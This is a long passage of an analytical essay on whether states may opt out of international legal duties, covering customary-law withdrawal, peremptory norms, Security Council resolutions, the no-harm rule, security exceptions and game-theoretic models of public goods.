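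On the usual view, a state can avoid a customary rule only as a persistent objector, by opposing the rule openly and consistently while it is forming. In the 1951 case usually cited for this, Britain complained that Norway had drawn the limits of its fishing waters across bays more than ten miles wide. The International Court of Justice found no general ten-mile rule, and added that such a rule could not have bound Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

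A state can exempt itself from a rule of customary international law only by objecting before the rule is established. The International Law Association, a body of scholars and practitioners, concluded in 2000 that there is no "subsequent objector" rule. Even states that became independent or took up the relevant activity after the rule was established cannot object. States that could object seldom do so for long. The United States, Britain and Japan insisted on territorial seas of three nautical miles, but all three eventually adopted twelve.

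### Whether a state may leave an established custom

*Withdrawing from International Custom*, by the American law professors Bradley and Gulati, argues that states should sometimes be able to withdraw lawfully from a customary rule after it has formed. States can usually leave a treaty, even though they negotiated it line by line and ratified it, but they may never leave a customary rule, which forms without a text or a vote. Nobody can say exactly how much practice is needed to create one. Lawyers also cite widely ratified treaties as evidence of custom, so a treaty's exit clause may be of little use to a state that leaves if the same rule has become custom.

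The ban on leaving customary law is also fairly recent. Bradley and Gulati found that several leading writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries let a state withdraw from at least some customary rules if it gave notice, and found no sign that this led to a surge of withdrawals. Opinion turned against withdrawal around the end of the nineteenth century, when a few Western powers controlled most lawmaking. Bradley and Gulati suspect that the change helped to hold new states and former colonies to rules they had no part in making. The persistent objector doctrine took hold only well after the Second World War, once the new states were numerous enough to make custom themselves.

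Their practical argument is that open withdrawal would be a better way to change custom than breaking it. A government that thinks a rule is out of date must now persuade nearly every other state, or break the rule and hope that others acquiesce. Suppose that custom forbids any screening of diplomatic bags, and some embassies begin smuggling weapons in them. A host country that announces it will X-ray all bags from next year has given fair warning and must expect the same treatment abroad, but under the present doctrine it is simply a lawbreaker. Because breaking custom is an accepted way of reforming it, other states learn little from a breach about the state that commits it. NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 was probably unlawful, yet it may have improved the reputation of the governments involved. If states could withdraw openly, those that broke a rule without withdrawing would look worse,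 so concern for their reputation would do more to deter them.

Bradley and Gulati would bar states from withdrawing from some customary rules. One example is a hypothetical duty to destroy biological weapons. A state that withdrew after the others had complied would gain a great advantage, and the others, foreseeing this, would never disarm. Bradley and Gulati would also keep structural rules mandatory, such as the duty to perform treaties in good faith. They would do the same for basic human rights, because governments cannot be trusted to speak for the people they abuse. For some of these rules they would also abolish the right to object early, which would make custom stricter than it is now.

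Older defences of the usual view are brief. Mark Villiger argued that other states have come to rely on the objector's earlier compliance. Bradley and Gulati reply that notice protects most reliance under treaties and could do so here. Waldock, who had tried to list which treaties a state could leave, held that either there is an international legal order or there is not. That argument is circular, since a state that uses a lawful right of exit breaks no law. Andrew Guzman has the more concrete worry that governments would withdraw just before violating a rule. He would let a state object late only when a rule first affects it significantly. Bradley and Gulati would instead require notice, and they point out that a state's interests can change more than once.

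In *Customary International Law and Withdrawal Rights in an Age of Treaties*, Bradley and Gulati (2010) respond to Anthea Roberts's criticism from a symposium on their article. Roberts regards custom as a safety net, a minimum core of duties for all states. She argues that states can accept exit clauses in treaties because custom, which has none, protects their key interests. Bradley and Gulati answer that she asserts this without showing it, and that standard accounts treat treaties and custom as separate and equal sources of law. They are right that "safety net" does not describe all custom, much of which concerns matters like the immunities of officials. But their objection does not refute her point about the rules that do protect vital interests.

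*Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) works out the limits a state would still face if it could leave customary international law on the terms that govern treaties. The state would have to act in good faith and give reasonable notice, and it would stay responsible for earlier violations. Because custom never has an exit clause, the state would also face the presumption against leaving a treaty that lacks one.

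The two sides are closest on duties not to harm other countries. Bradley and Gulati accept that harm across borders gives some support to a ban on exit. But they doubt that custom will produce effective rules there, because states that profit from the harm will resist and others will cheat if nobody checks. They observe that governments turned to treaties, Council resolutions and international bodies to deal with global warming, small arms, financial contagion and terrorist financing. No international court has recognised a general right to leave an established custom, so a government planning to leave a treaty has to assume that it has no such right.

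### Peremptory norms and duties owed to everyone

States cannot escape a peremptory norm by objecting to it early or by agreeing among themselves to set it aside. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it, and Article 64 ends any older treaty that conflicts with a new peremptory norm. The International Law Commission's non-exhaustive list of these norms includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, torture and racial discrimination. Two governments therefore could not validly agree to enslave a minority, even if both ratified the agreement and nobody else protested.

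An obligation *erga omnes* is a duty a state owes to the international community as a whole, so any other state, injured or not, may invoke a breach. The International Court of Justice set out the idea in 1970, in a dispute over Barcelona Traction, a power company. Its examples included the bans on aggression and genocide and protection from slavery and racial discrimination. The legal scholar Pezzano notes that lawyers often count the same examples as peremptory norms. This overlap makes the two ideas easy to confuse.

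An obligation *erga omnes* is owed to every state, so any state may complain of a breach, while a peremptory rule is one that states cannot set aside. Suppose that Ruritania owes every state a customary duty not to pollute a shared sea, and it signs a treaty with one neighbour in which each agrees to tolerate the other's dumping. If the duty is *erga omnes* but not peremptory, the treaty can be valid between the two of them, but it does not bind the other coastal states, which can still demand that the dumping stop. If the duty is peremptory, the treaty is void even between the two of them. All peremptory norms create obligations *erga omnes*, but an obligation can be *erga omnes* without being peremptory.

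A state's right to complain of a breach does not give a court jurisdiction to hear the complaint. Portugal relied on East Timor's right to self-determination when it sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia, which then occupied the territory. In 1995 the International Court of Justice accepted that this right was *erga omnes*, but refused to decide the case because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction.

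### The Inter-American Court's opinion on irreversible harm

In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights became the first international court to recognise a peremptory prohibition on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment. It did so in *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an advisory opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested. The judges adopted the finding by four votes to three, according to Cardoso Campos (2025) in *When climate reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*.

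The majority reasoned that peremptory rules already protect certain fundamental rights, and that people cannot enjoy those rights if ecosystems lose the balance that supports life. It also relied on the principle of effectiveness, which holds that judges should read the law so that it achieves its purpose. It concluded that a ban on destroying that balance must have the same rank as the protections that depend on it. If this is right, no state can escape the ban by leaving a treaty or by having objected early, and all states must cooperate to end violations.

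The Court's reasoning is weakest on Article 53, under which a norm becomes peremptory when the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises it as one. The International Law Commission takes this to mean a very large and representative majority of states. The Court derived its norm mainly from principle and did not show acceptance on that scale. Markus Gehring defends the result in Verfassungsblog's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025) but concedes that the Court did not follow the Commission's method. He notes that governments from several regions, including Burkina Faso's, had argued for peremptory status before the International Court of Justice, and acknowledges that others contested it. He also proposes reading the test more flexibly where human survival is at stake. That would substitute the gravity of a danger for the agreement of states that Article 53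 requires.

Cerqueira, in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)*, is more critical. He argues that existing peremptory norms forbid particular conduct, such as torture or genocide, but that the rights this conduct violates are not themselves peremptory. In his view, the majority therefore could not infer that whatever sustains those rights is peremptory. He also argues that the majority confused peremptory norms with obligations *erga omnes*. The Court's president, Nancy Hernández López, drew the same distinction in her dissent, and a few weeks later the International Court of Justice classed the duty to prevent significant climate harm as *erga omnes* without calling it peremptory. Another dissenter, Patricia Pérez Goldberg, noted that in November 2023 the same court had only urged the "progressive recognition" of such a norm, and asked how a consensus could have formed so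 soon.

Cerqueira cites a precedent for what may happen next. In 2006 the Inter-American Court declared the duty to investigate crimes against humanity peremptory, but no other international court followed, and the Inter-American Court's own recent judgments have avoided the point. Hernández López, in Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026), called the new finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" and described it as an invitation to debate. Courts in Latin America may well use it, since the Inter-American Court expects national authorities to apply its standards. Governments elsewhere can treat it as the view of four judges on a regional court, and for now they would have the stronger argument.

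### Treaties that a state cannot leave

Some duties persist because an attempt to leave fails. North Korea tried to withdraw from the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997 and could not. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* concludes that the drafters left out an exit on purpose. It cites the covenant's optional protocol and the convention against racial discrimination, which the UN had adopted a year before the covenant, both of which expressly allow denunciation. The covenant itself also lets a party withdraw its consent to complaints by other states.

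That comparison is good evidence of what the drafters intended, but it weakens the Committee's other argument, that a treaty codifying universal rights is inherently permanent. The ban on racial discrimination is as fundamental as anything in the covenant, yet a state may leave the treaty that sets it out. The Committee added that the people of the territory keep their rights when the government changes or the state breaks up. Bradley and Gulati read this as a response to governments that don't faithfully represent their own people, and treat it as one of the better reasons to forbid exit.

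Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago both left the optional protocol around the same time, during disputes over the death penalty. Prisoners could no longer bring new complaints to the Committee, which had been one way to assert their rights under the covenant. They kept those rights because both states remained parties to the covenant.

The UN Charter has no exit clause either, but its drafting history suggests that members can leave. At the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, delegates recorded that the organisation would not compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel obliged to leave. This looks like the kind of evidence of intention that would permit withdrawal under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, although the Convention does not apply to the Charter.

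In 1965 Indonesia informed the UN by letter that it was leaving, in protest at Malaysia, whose creation it opposed, taking a seat on the Security Council. In September 1966, under new leadership, it told the UN that it would "resume full co-operation". The president of the General Assembly proposed treating the absence as a break in cooperation, no member objected, and Indonesia took its seat again without applying for admission. An application would have needed the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member could have blocked. Officially, then, Indonesia had been a member throughout, with all a member's duties, so the case did not settle whether states have a right to leave the UN.

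### Duties that the Security Council imposes

UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over other treaties. In 1992 Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try two bombing suspects at home, but the Council ordered it to meet demands for their surrender. The International Court of Justice refused to protect that right while the case was pending, because the Council's order prevailed over the treaty.

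The Council can use this power to restore duties that a state has tried to escape. Resolution 1718 of October 2006 required North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and to act in accordance with the obligations of parties to the NPT. After that, it mattered much less whether North Korea had validly withdrawn from the treaty, because it owed the same conduct as a UN member. North Korea ignored the order and continued its weapons programme in breach of international law.

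Until 2001 the UN Security Council had mostly directed its orders at particular countries, groups or crises. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, its fifteen members adopted Resolution 1373, which set general rules with no end date. It required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists safe haven. Many of these duties came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified by the time of the attacks, so the resolution bound nearly all UN members to duties they had not yet accepted by treaty.

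The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. The resolution forbids states to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass laws against such efforts and to control sensitive materials and exports. Existing treaties on these weapons mostly covered governments' own actions. Several states, including Pakistan, complained that the Council was legislating for countries that had no vote on the resolution. Council members consulted for months, stated that the resolution would not alter obligations under the main weapons treaties, and let each state choose "appropriate effective" controls before adopting it unanimously. Implementation has been slow and uneven, and the committee that monitors it can review reports and arrange assistance but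 cannot punish states that fail to comply.

A state that left the UN would probably no longer be legally bound by these Security Council resolutions. Article 25 of the UN Charter refers only to members. Article 2(6) requires the organisation to ensure that non-members act on its principles where peace requires it, but probably does not bind them by itself. However, the Council can order the UN's 193 members to impose sanctions on a non-member, which would leave it few countries to trade with.

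The veto is the more serious limit. A binding resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States, so the Council will not impose a general duty that any of these five firmly opposes. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft that would have treated climate change as a security concern, although twelve members supported it and it imposed no duty to cut emissions. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 passed because all five were more worried about terrorists than about the new duties.

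Once adopted, a Security Council resolution without an end date has some protection, because any permanent member can veto its repeal. Monitoring bodies whose mandates need renewal are easier to lose. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

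## Telling a domestic matter from a common threat

A government that dislikes an international rule often argues that the subject is its own business. The United Nations Charter gives this argument some support. Article 2(7) bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, such as Security Council sanctions, which a permanent member can veto.

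The article protects less than its wording suggests. It restrains the UN but does not release any state from a treaty or from customary law. UN bodies have also not generally treated discussion and criticism as intervention. In 1946 India complained to the General Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin. South Africa answered that this was a domestic matter, but the Assembly passed a resolution on it anyway.

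### How a subject stops being domestic

The leading statement of what "domestic" means is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 4, Nationality Decrees Issued in Tunis and Morocco* (1923). In November 1921 France gave French nationality to many people born in Tunisia and the French zone of Morocco who had a foreign parent also born there. Some were British subjects of Maltese descent. Britain protested, failed to get arbitration, and took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. The League's Covenant barred the Council from recommending a settlement on a matter "solely within the domestic jurisdiction" of one party, and France argued that nationality was such a matter.

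The Court held that whether a matter was domestic was an "essentially relative" question that depended on "the development of international relations". In 1923 international law left nationality, in principle, to each state, but if a state had limited its freedom by treaty, a dispute about that treaty was international. A complaining state could not make a dispute international merely by taking it to the Council or mentioning a treaty. The treaties it relied on had to appear, on a provisional view, legally relevant to the dispute. Britain had such treaties, so France lost on this point. The Court did not decide whether the decrees were lawful, and the two governments later settled by letting some of the people affected decline French nationality.

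Under this test, a domestic matter is one that international law does not regulate. The Court accepted that such a matter might "very closely concern the interests of more than one State", so harm to outsiders does not by itself make a subject international. The opinion helps lawyers work out whether a rule exists today, but it is no help to negotiators deciding whether there should be one.

### The duty not to harm other states

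The main customary duty to protect outsiders from what a state does or allows on its own territory came from a dispute over smoke. Sulphur dioxide from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal ordered controls on the smelter but did not close it.

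The ruling was a weak precedent because Canada had already accepted responsibility for past damage and the tribunal borrowed much of its reasoning from disputes between U.S. states. The International Court of Justice later gave the principle firmer support. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in the Corfu Channel, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In 1996 it confirmed that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control.

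The no-harm rule now requires states to exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states or to areas beyond national jurisdiction. Due diligence means the care expected of a responsible government, and the required care increases with the danger. In 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled on a case that Argentina had brought over a Uruguayan pulp mill on their shared river. It held that a state must assess a project's effects in advance if the project may cause significant harm across a border. It also found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina in time but had taken enough care over pollution, and the mill kept running.

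A state that takes proper care does not break the rule, even if harm occurs. The rule does not require a state to get its neighbours' consent to a dangerous project or to admit their inspectors. It is also easier to apply when one smelter pollutes one valley than when harm has thousands of sources.

### Common concern

In 1988 Malta asked the UN to declare the climate part of the "common heritage of mankind", a label that states had applied to the deep seabed and that implies shared management. The General Assembly chose the weaker phrase "common concern of mankind" to describe climate change. The preambles of the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity both include the idea. The next line of the biodiversity convention reaffirms that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources.

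A common concern of humankind is a subject in which every state has a legitimate interest, even where it lies within one state's borders. Brazil, for example, may not dismiss a question about the Amazon as interference. But the concept does not oblige Brazil to save any particular forest, or other states to pay for it. Thomas Cottier, a Swiss trade lawyer, proposes attaching duties to the concept, including a duty to act against states that refuse to cooperate, but governments have not accepted this. The International Law Commission left the phrase out of its 2015 draft on protecting the atmosphere because the phrase's legal effects were unclear, then restored it in the preamble of the final text in 2021.

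### The argument for denying an opt-out

Existing law therefore gives states a duty of care and a right to take an interest. Some proposals go further and would forbid states to refuse or leave certain rules. Call a duty meant to prevent grave harm that crosses borders, and that the states exposed cannot prevent alone, a common-threat obligation. The case for making it inescapable has four premises:

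1. The state's conduct exposes people outside it to grave harm.
2. Those people, and their governments, cannot protect themselves alone.
3. Voluntary cooperation will fail if states may leave.
4. A binding rule would work, and would cost less than the harm it prevents.

Much depends on the word "grave", because almost everything a large country does affects outsiders. When the American central bank raises interest rates, borrowers abroad may default. Weil's *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983) warns against letting the importance of a subject decide how strongly a rule binds. Tasioulas's *In Defence of Relative Normativity* (1996) takes Weil's fear to be that such judgments make it uncertain which rules exist and whom they bind, and that powerful states exploit the uncertainty.

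States can reduce the problem by defining the danger before a dispute begins. The 1991 Espoo Convention on cross-border environmental assessment lists the projects it covers, such as oil refineries, nuclear reactors and power stations above a stated heat output. Lists work well for familiar hazards, but a new technology has no accident record, so any threshold is partly a guess and someone must have the power to revise it.

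Outsiders can also do more for themselves than the argument assumes. They can vaccinate, build sea walls, or pay the state that is causing the harm. In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) gives the example of a state whose smoke harms its neighbour. Suppose that filters would cost the polluter 60, and that cleaner air is worth 20 to the polluter and 90 to the neighbour. Together they would gain 50, but the polluter would lose 40, so it refuses. Economists call the filters a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the winner gains more than the loser loses. If the neighbour pays the polluter 50, the polluter ends up 10 better off and the neighbour 40, which makes the deal a Pareto improvement, in which nobody loses. States have made such payments. Under a 1976 convention, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland helped pay to keep salt from French potash mines out of the Rhine.

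Such bargains become harder as more states take part. If thirty neighbours each stand to gain 3, each has a reason to let the others pay. Guzman compares the 23 states that negotiated the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with the 153 in the World Trade Organization in 2012, when its latest round of talks had run for eleven years without agreement. Payment also rewards a state for threatening harm, and poor countries may have nothing to offer. Even so, outsiders may be able to pay a state or defend themselves, which is a good reason to check those options before taking away the state's choice.

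The premise that cooperation fails if states may leave is the argument's weakest as a general statement. Most treaties have exit clauses, and few have lost a party. Nearly every country belongs to the Universal Postal Union because each gains from delivering the others' mail. The premise holds best where a state pays most of the cost of a rule and outsiders receive most of the benefit, as with the filters. But banning withdrawal does not solve the problem in that case, because the polluter can decline to join. The argument therefore leads to a rule that binds states without their consent, which goes much further than a treaty without an exit.

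A state that never agreed to such a rule may ignore it, because international law has little coercive enforcement. Guzman replies that a rule can do good without full compliance. Soldiers commit war crimes in nearly every war, but the prohibition is worthwhile if it makes them rarer. This argument is persuasive where each act of compliance prevents some harm, but less so where one violator can cause the whole disaster.

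The costs are also open to challenge, because a rule can save the world more than it costs and still ruin a country whose economy depends on the banned activity. Sharing the burden or compensating the losers can address this if the payments are part of the rule. If help is only promised for later, the bound state has no way to insist on it.

### Whether consent should be enough to refuse

Guzman considers three reasons for requiring consent. The first is that states are more likely to obey rules they have accepted. He answers that consent achieves this partly by weakening the rules, and that everyone would obey a law that demanded nothing new, such as one ordering people to breathe. The second is that consent is supposed to make rules legitimate, yet few people would admire a parliament in which every member could veto every bill. The third, which he takes most seriously, is that a veto protects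 states from harmful rules. He objects that the same veto blocks rules that would help nearly everyone, and so favours the status quo.

The polluter he describes has more freedom than any real one, because the no-harm rule binds even states that never agreed to it. But the rule leaves so much room for argument about how much care a state must take and what harm counts as significant that a real polluter still bargains from a strong position.

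Guzman's remedy is much milder than his title suggests. He regards a world legislature as utopian and expects the veto to keep hampering the Security Council. He wants international organisations to issue recommendations more boldly, and governments to put more pressure on states that ignore them. He admits that the organisations' officials would be unelected and that correcting their mistakes would normally require unanimous agreement.

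Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) gives reason to worry about this remedy. It found that international law on competition, climate change and the financing of terrorism remained largely consensual, but that governments increasingly worked around it through informal bodies and unilateral action, often in strongly hierarchical ways. The Financial Action Task Force, which has about forty members, is one such informal body. Its standards on money laundering are only recommendations, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of customers there. Countries outside the group cannot practically ignore these standards, even though they have no vote on them. Bolder recommendations could therefore strengthen the states that already dominate such bodies. The same facts also weaken the case for consent, because a weak state can keep its veto over treaties and still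 lose control of the outcome.

Weil's deeper objection concerns pluralism. He thought governments with incompatible beliefs can live together only under a law that rests on each state's consent, takes no ideological side, and can be identified without value judgments. Otherwise, a majority in some international forum will present its own values as everyone's obligations. He directed this objection at peremptory norms and obligations *erga omnes*, among other doctrines. Alvarez observes in *The Relativity Apocalypse Is Nigh* that few lawyers dispute those concepts today.

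Weil's argument lost in practice, but that does not make it wrong. Tasioulas objects that Weil largely assumed, without showing it, that the older, consent-based law had secured peace and cooperation. He still takes Weil's warning seriously. In *Prosper Weil and the Mask of Classicism* he argues that lawyers often claim to find custom by the traditional method while relying on judgments about which rules are desirable. If they hide those judgments, authoritarian governments can more easily exploit the same technique. This is a reason to base common-threat obligations on an openly negotiated text rather than on a judge's finding that the duty already existed.

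A more recent defence rests on democracy. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, treats a democratic state's refusal as an exception to the authority of international law, which she thinks does not come from consent. Reasonable people disagree about justice, and no world parliament exists to settle the disagreement, so requiring the consent of democratic states gives their peoples an equal voice. The exception must respect basic political equality, and consent must be free, fair and informed.

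A people's claim to govern itself is a better defence of opting out than sovereignty alone, and a dictatorship can make much less use of it. The defence is weakest when voters in one democracy approve a risk that falls mainly on people who cannot vote there. Those people have an equal claim to govern themselves, and the decision has taken away part of their ability to do so.

A world vote would not easily fix this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* asks why law should depend on each state's agreement when it could prevent wars or slow climate change if all states complied. But it reports the philosopher Thomas Christiano's doubts about global democracy: civil society is weak at that level, countries have unequal stakes in each decision, and some groups would lose every vote. He prefers a fair association of democratic states with limits on the right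 to refuse. The entry also discusses subsidiarity, the principle that the most local level capable of deciding a question should decide it. Together, these ideas support binding states on the dangerous conduct itself while letting them choose how to comply.

### Four hard cases

Classifying whole subjects, with health as a domestic matter and climate as a common threat, puts some conduct in the wrong category. The premises give clearer answers when applied to particular conduct.

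| Conduct | Can outsiders protect themselves? | What a common duty could cover | What stays domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination policy | Mostly, by vaccinating their own people | Limits on exporting a disease close to eradication | Which vaccines to offer or require |
| Coal plants | Not from the carbon dioxide | National emissions; smoke that crosses a border | Which plants to close and what replaces them |
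| Concealing an outbreak | Not before they know of it | Prompt warning and sharing of facts | Most treatment and public health policy |
| A risky laboratory | Hardly, if a new germ spreads easily | Containment, advance assessment, reports of accidents | Funding and most research choices |

**Vaccination** is the closest of the four to a purely domestic matter. A country with low measles vaccination coverage will export some cases, but others can protect most of their people with the same vaccine. Compulsory vaccination also raises questions about bodily freedom on which democracies differ. Polio is an exception, because once the world is close to eradicating a disease, one remaining reservoir can undo decades of work elsewhere. In 2014 the World Health Organization recommended that Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria, which were then exporting the virus, ensure that residents had a vaccine dose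 before travelling abroad. This recommendation covered international travel and left routine vaccination to each government.

Whether coal is a domestic matter or a common threat depends on whether one looks at a single plant or a country's total emissions. A large plant emits roughly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about one part in six thousand of the world's fossil emissions. No single plant's carbon dioxide causes grave harm, so a government could defend each of its plants in turn and never have to close one. A duty is better applied to the country's total emissions, and the government can then choose between closing plants, capturing carbon and cutting elsewhere. The no-harm rule can still apply to a single plant if its soot and sulphur drift across a border, as it did to one smelter.

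Concealing an outbreak is the clearest case of a common threat. Foreign governments cannot screen travellers or prepare hospitals for a disease they have not heard of, and a warning is easy to send. The first cases of SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003, and the disease went on to kill nearly 800 people. There is a serious objection, however, that a duty to report will work badly if other states are free to punish an honest report with needless travel bans. India lost trade and tourism on a large scale after it reported plague in 1994.

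The laboratory is a harder case because the harm may never happen. The Trail tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can provide for a leak that hasn't occurred. Due diligence is more useful because it requires assessment beforehand. Most laboratories pose no threat beyond their neighbourhood, so a rule covering them all would be too costly to justify. A rule for the few that handle germs able to start a pandemic would be easier to justify, though scientists dispute which experiments it should cover. Voluntary cooperation has had some success. After eradicating smallpox, governments followed resolutions that were only recommendations and gathered the known stocks of the virus in one American and one Russian laboratory, which WHO teams inspect.

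A ministry of health may therefore be free to set its own vaccination schedule but still have to report some outbreaks urgently to the rest of the world. Letting states opt out of rules on domestic matters is no reason to let them opt out of rules on common threats. Some proposals for AI would similarly separate binding international rules from national ones.

### National-security exemptions

Even a duty that passes every test may exempt states on national security grounds. Some treaties exclude military activity from their scope. The main convention on pollution from ships does not apply to warships, though it asks governments to have them comply as far as is reasonable, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. Other treaties cover the activity but let a party depart from the rules for security reasons. A court has little to examine when an activity is excluded,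 but an exception leaves room for review, and the dispute is then over how far that review can go.

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2016 Russia restricted road and rail traffic carrying Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization, Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs, so the panel hearing the case had no power to review them. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that each state could judge for itself whether the exception applied.

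In April 2019 the panel rejected Russia's argument that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. Whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for the panel. Russia could decide what its essential interests were and what measures it needed, but it had to do so in good faith, and the measures needed at least a plausible link to the emergency. Russia met the test and won the case, because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014.

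That division of labour suits common threats fairly well. A government keeps control over its defence policy, while outsiders can check whether the danger it cites is real and related to the rule it wants to break. In 2020 another panel used the same approach in a case against Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar. It accepted that the break in relations could justify keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not refusing to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes.

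Review has been less effective against a stronger state. In 2022 panels found that no emergency of the required kind justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States denied that the panels had authority to judge its security and appealed to the organisation's Appellate Body. That body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges, so the rulings never became binding.

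Leaving out the exemption does not guarantee scrutiny either. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no such exemption, because military programmes are what it bans, but it also has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other parties could ask the Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

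## How much harm one absent state does

A state may be outside a rule because it never joined, has left, or claims an exemption. The damage to everyone else depends less on the reason than on how the protection works. If one country in ten stops cutting its emissions, the world keeps most of the benefit of the other nine countries' cuts, but if one in ten stops vaccinating against a disease close to eradication, the disease survives.

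### Sum, weakest effort and best effort

Economists call this kind of protection a public good because it reaches those who don't contribute as well as those who do, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. Earlier economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does.

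Suppose ten states contribute to a common defence. The leading state contributes 20 units and the other nine contribute 10 each. In the formulas, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the contributions and *X* is the protection that every state receives.

| Rule | Formula | All ten contribute | An ordinary state stops | The leading state stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*₁₀ | 110 | 100 | 90 |
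| Weakest effort | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Best effort | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀) | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Under the sum rule, the loss is proportional to what the absent state contributed. Under the weakest-effort rule, any state, however small, can reduce everyone's protection to nothing by leaving. Under the best-effort rule, the nine ordinary states could all leave without changing the level of protection.

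A state's incentive to leave also depends on the rule. Under the weakest-effort rule, a state that stops contributing loses its own protection too, so it gains little by leaving the work to others. Under the best-effort rule, each state has reason to wait for another to act, since a second effort adds nothing. Hirshleifer therefore expected the shortfall to be milder than usual under the weakest-effort rule and worse under the best-effort rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for this in laboratory experiments where players moved in turn.

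That is reassuring about weakest-link problems only if every state values the protection and can contribute. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests that the world may have eradicated smallpox only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. A government in that position needs help or a ceasefire, and a penalty for leaving a treaty would not make it vaccinate.

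In a chapter of the same volume, the economist Scott Barrett explains when a single state will pay for everyone. If the state with the most to gain would gain more than the whole cost, it will probably act, as the United States did on polio vaccines. If no state would gain that much alone but several would together, they have to share the cost, as European governments did to found the physics laboratory CERN under a 1953 treaty. If a state leaves such a group, the rest have to pay more, and the project could end.

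Many dangers probably fall between these rules. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to the original article, gives a formula for cases between the sum and the weakest link. The formula multiplies each contribution by a weight that depends on its rank from smallest to largest, then adds the results. If every weight is 1, this gives the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it gives the weakest link. Suppose instead that ten states contribute 10 units each, with a weight of 1 for the smallest contribution and 0.1 for each of the others. Protection is then 19. If one state stops contributing, protection falls to 9, a loss of just over half.

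### Which agreements hold together without penalties

One premise of the previous section's argument for denying an opt-out was that voluntary cooperation fails if states may leave. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) tests this premise for the sum rule, using a model that can be illustrated with ten identical states. Each state that acts loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so none does. If all ten act, each receives 10, for a net gain of 6.5.

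In the model, each state first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then choose together whether to act, and the outsiders choose separately. If *k* members act, each of them nets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*. Acting therefore benefits the members only if there are at least four of them. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit.

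A coalition of four is stable. Each member nets 0.5, but if one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop and the state that left would get nothing. No outsider wants to join, because a fifth member would net 1.5 and a state that stays out gets 4. A coalition of five breaks up for the same reason, since a member that leaves gets 4 while the remaining four continue.

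The six outsiders each gain 4, and the four members each gain 0.5. Together the ten states gain 26, compared with 65 if all of them acted.

Ten members could try to deter anyone from leaving by threatening to stop if one does, but by carrying out the threat, the remaining nine would give up the 5.5 each that they still net by continuing. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which other governments implemented after the United States declined to ratify it.

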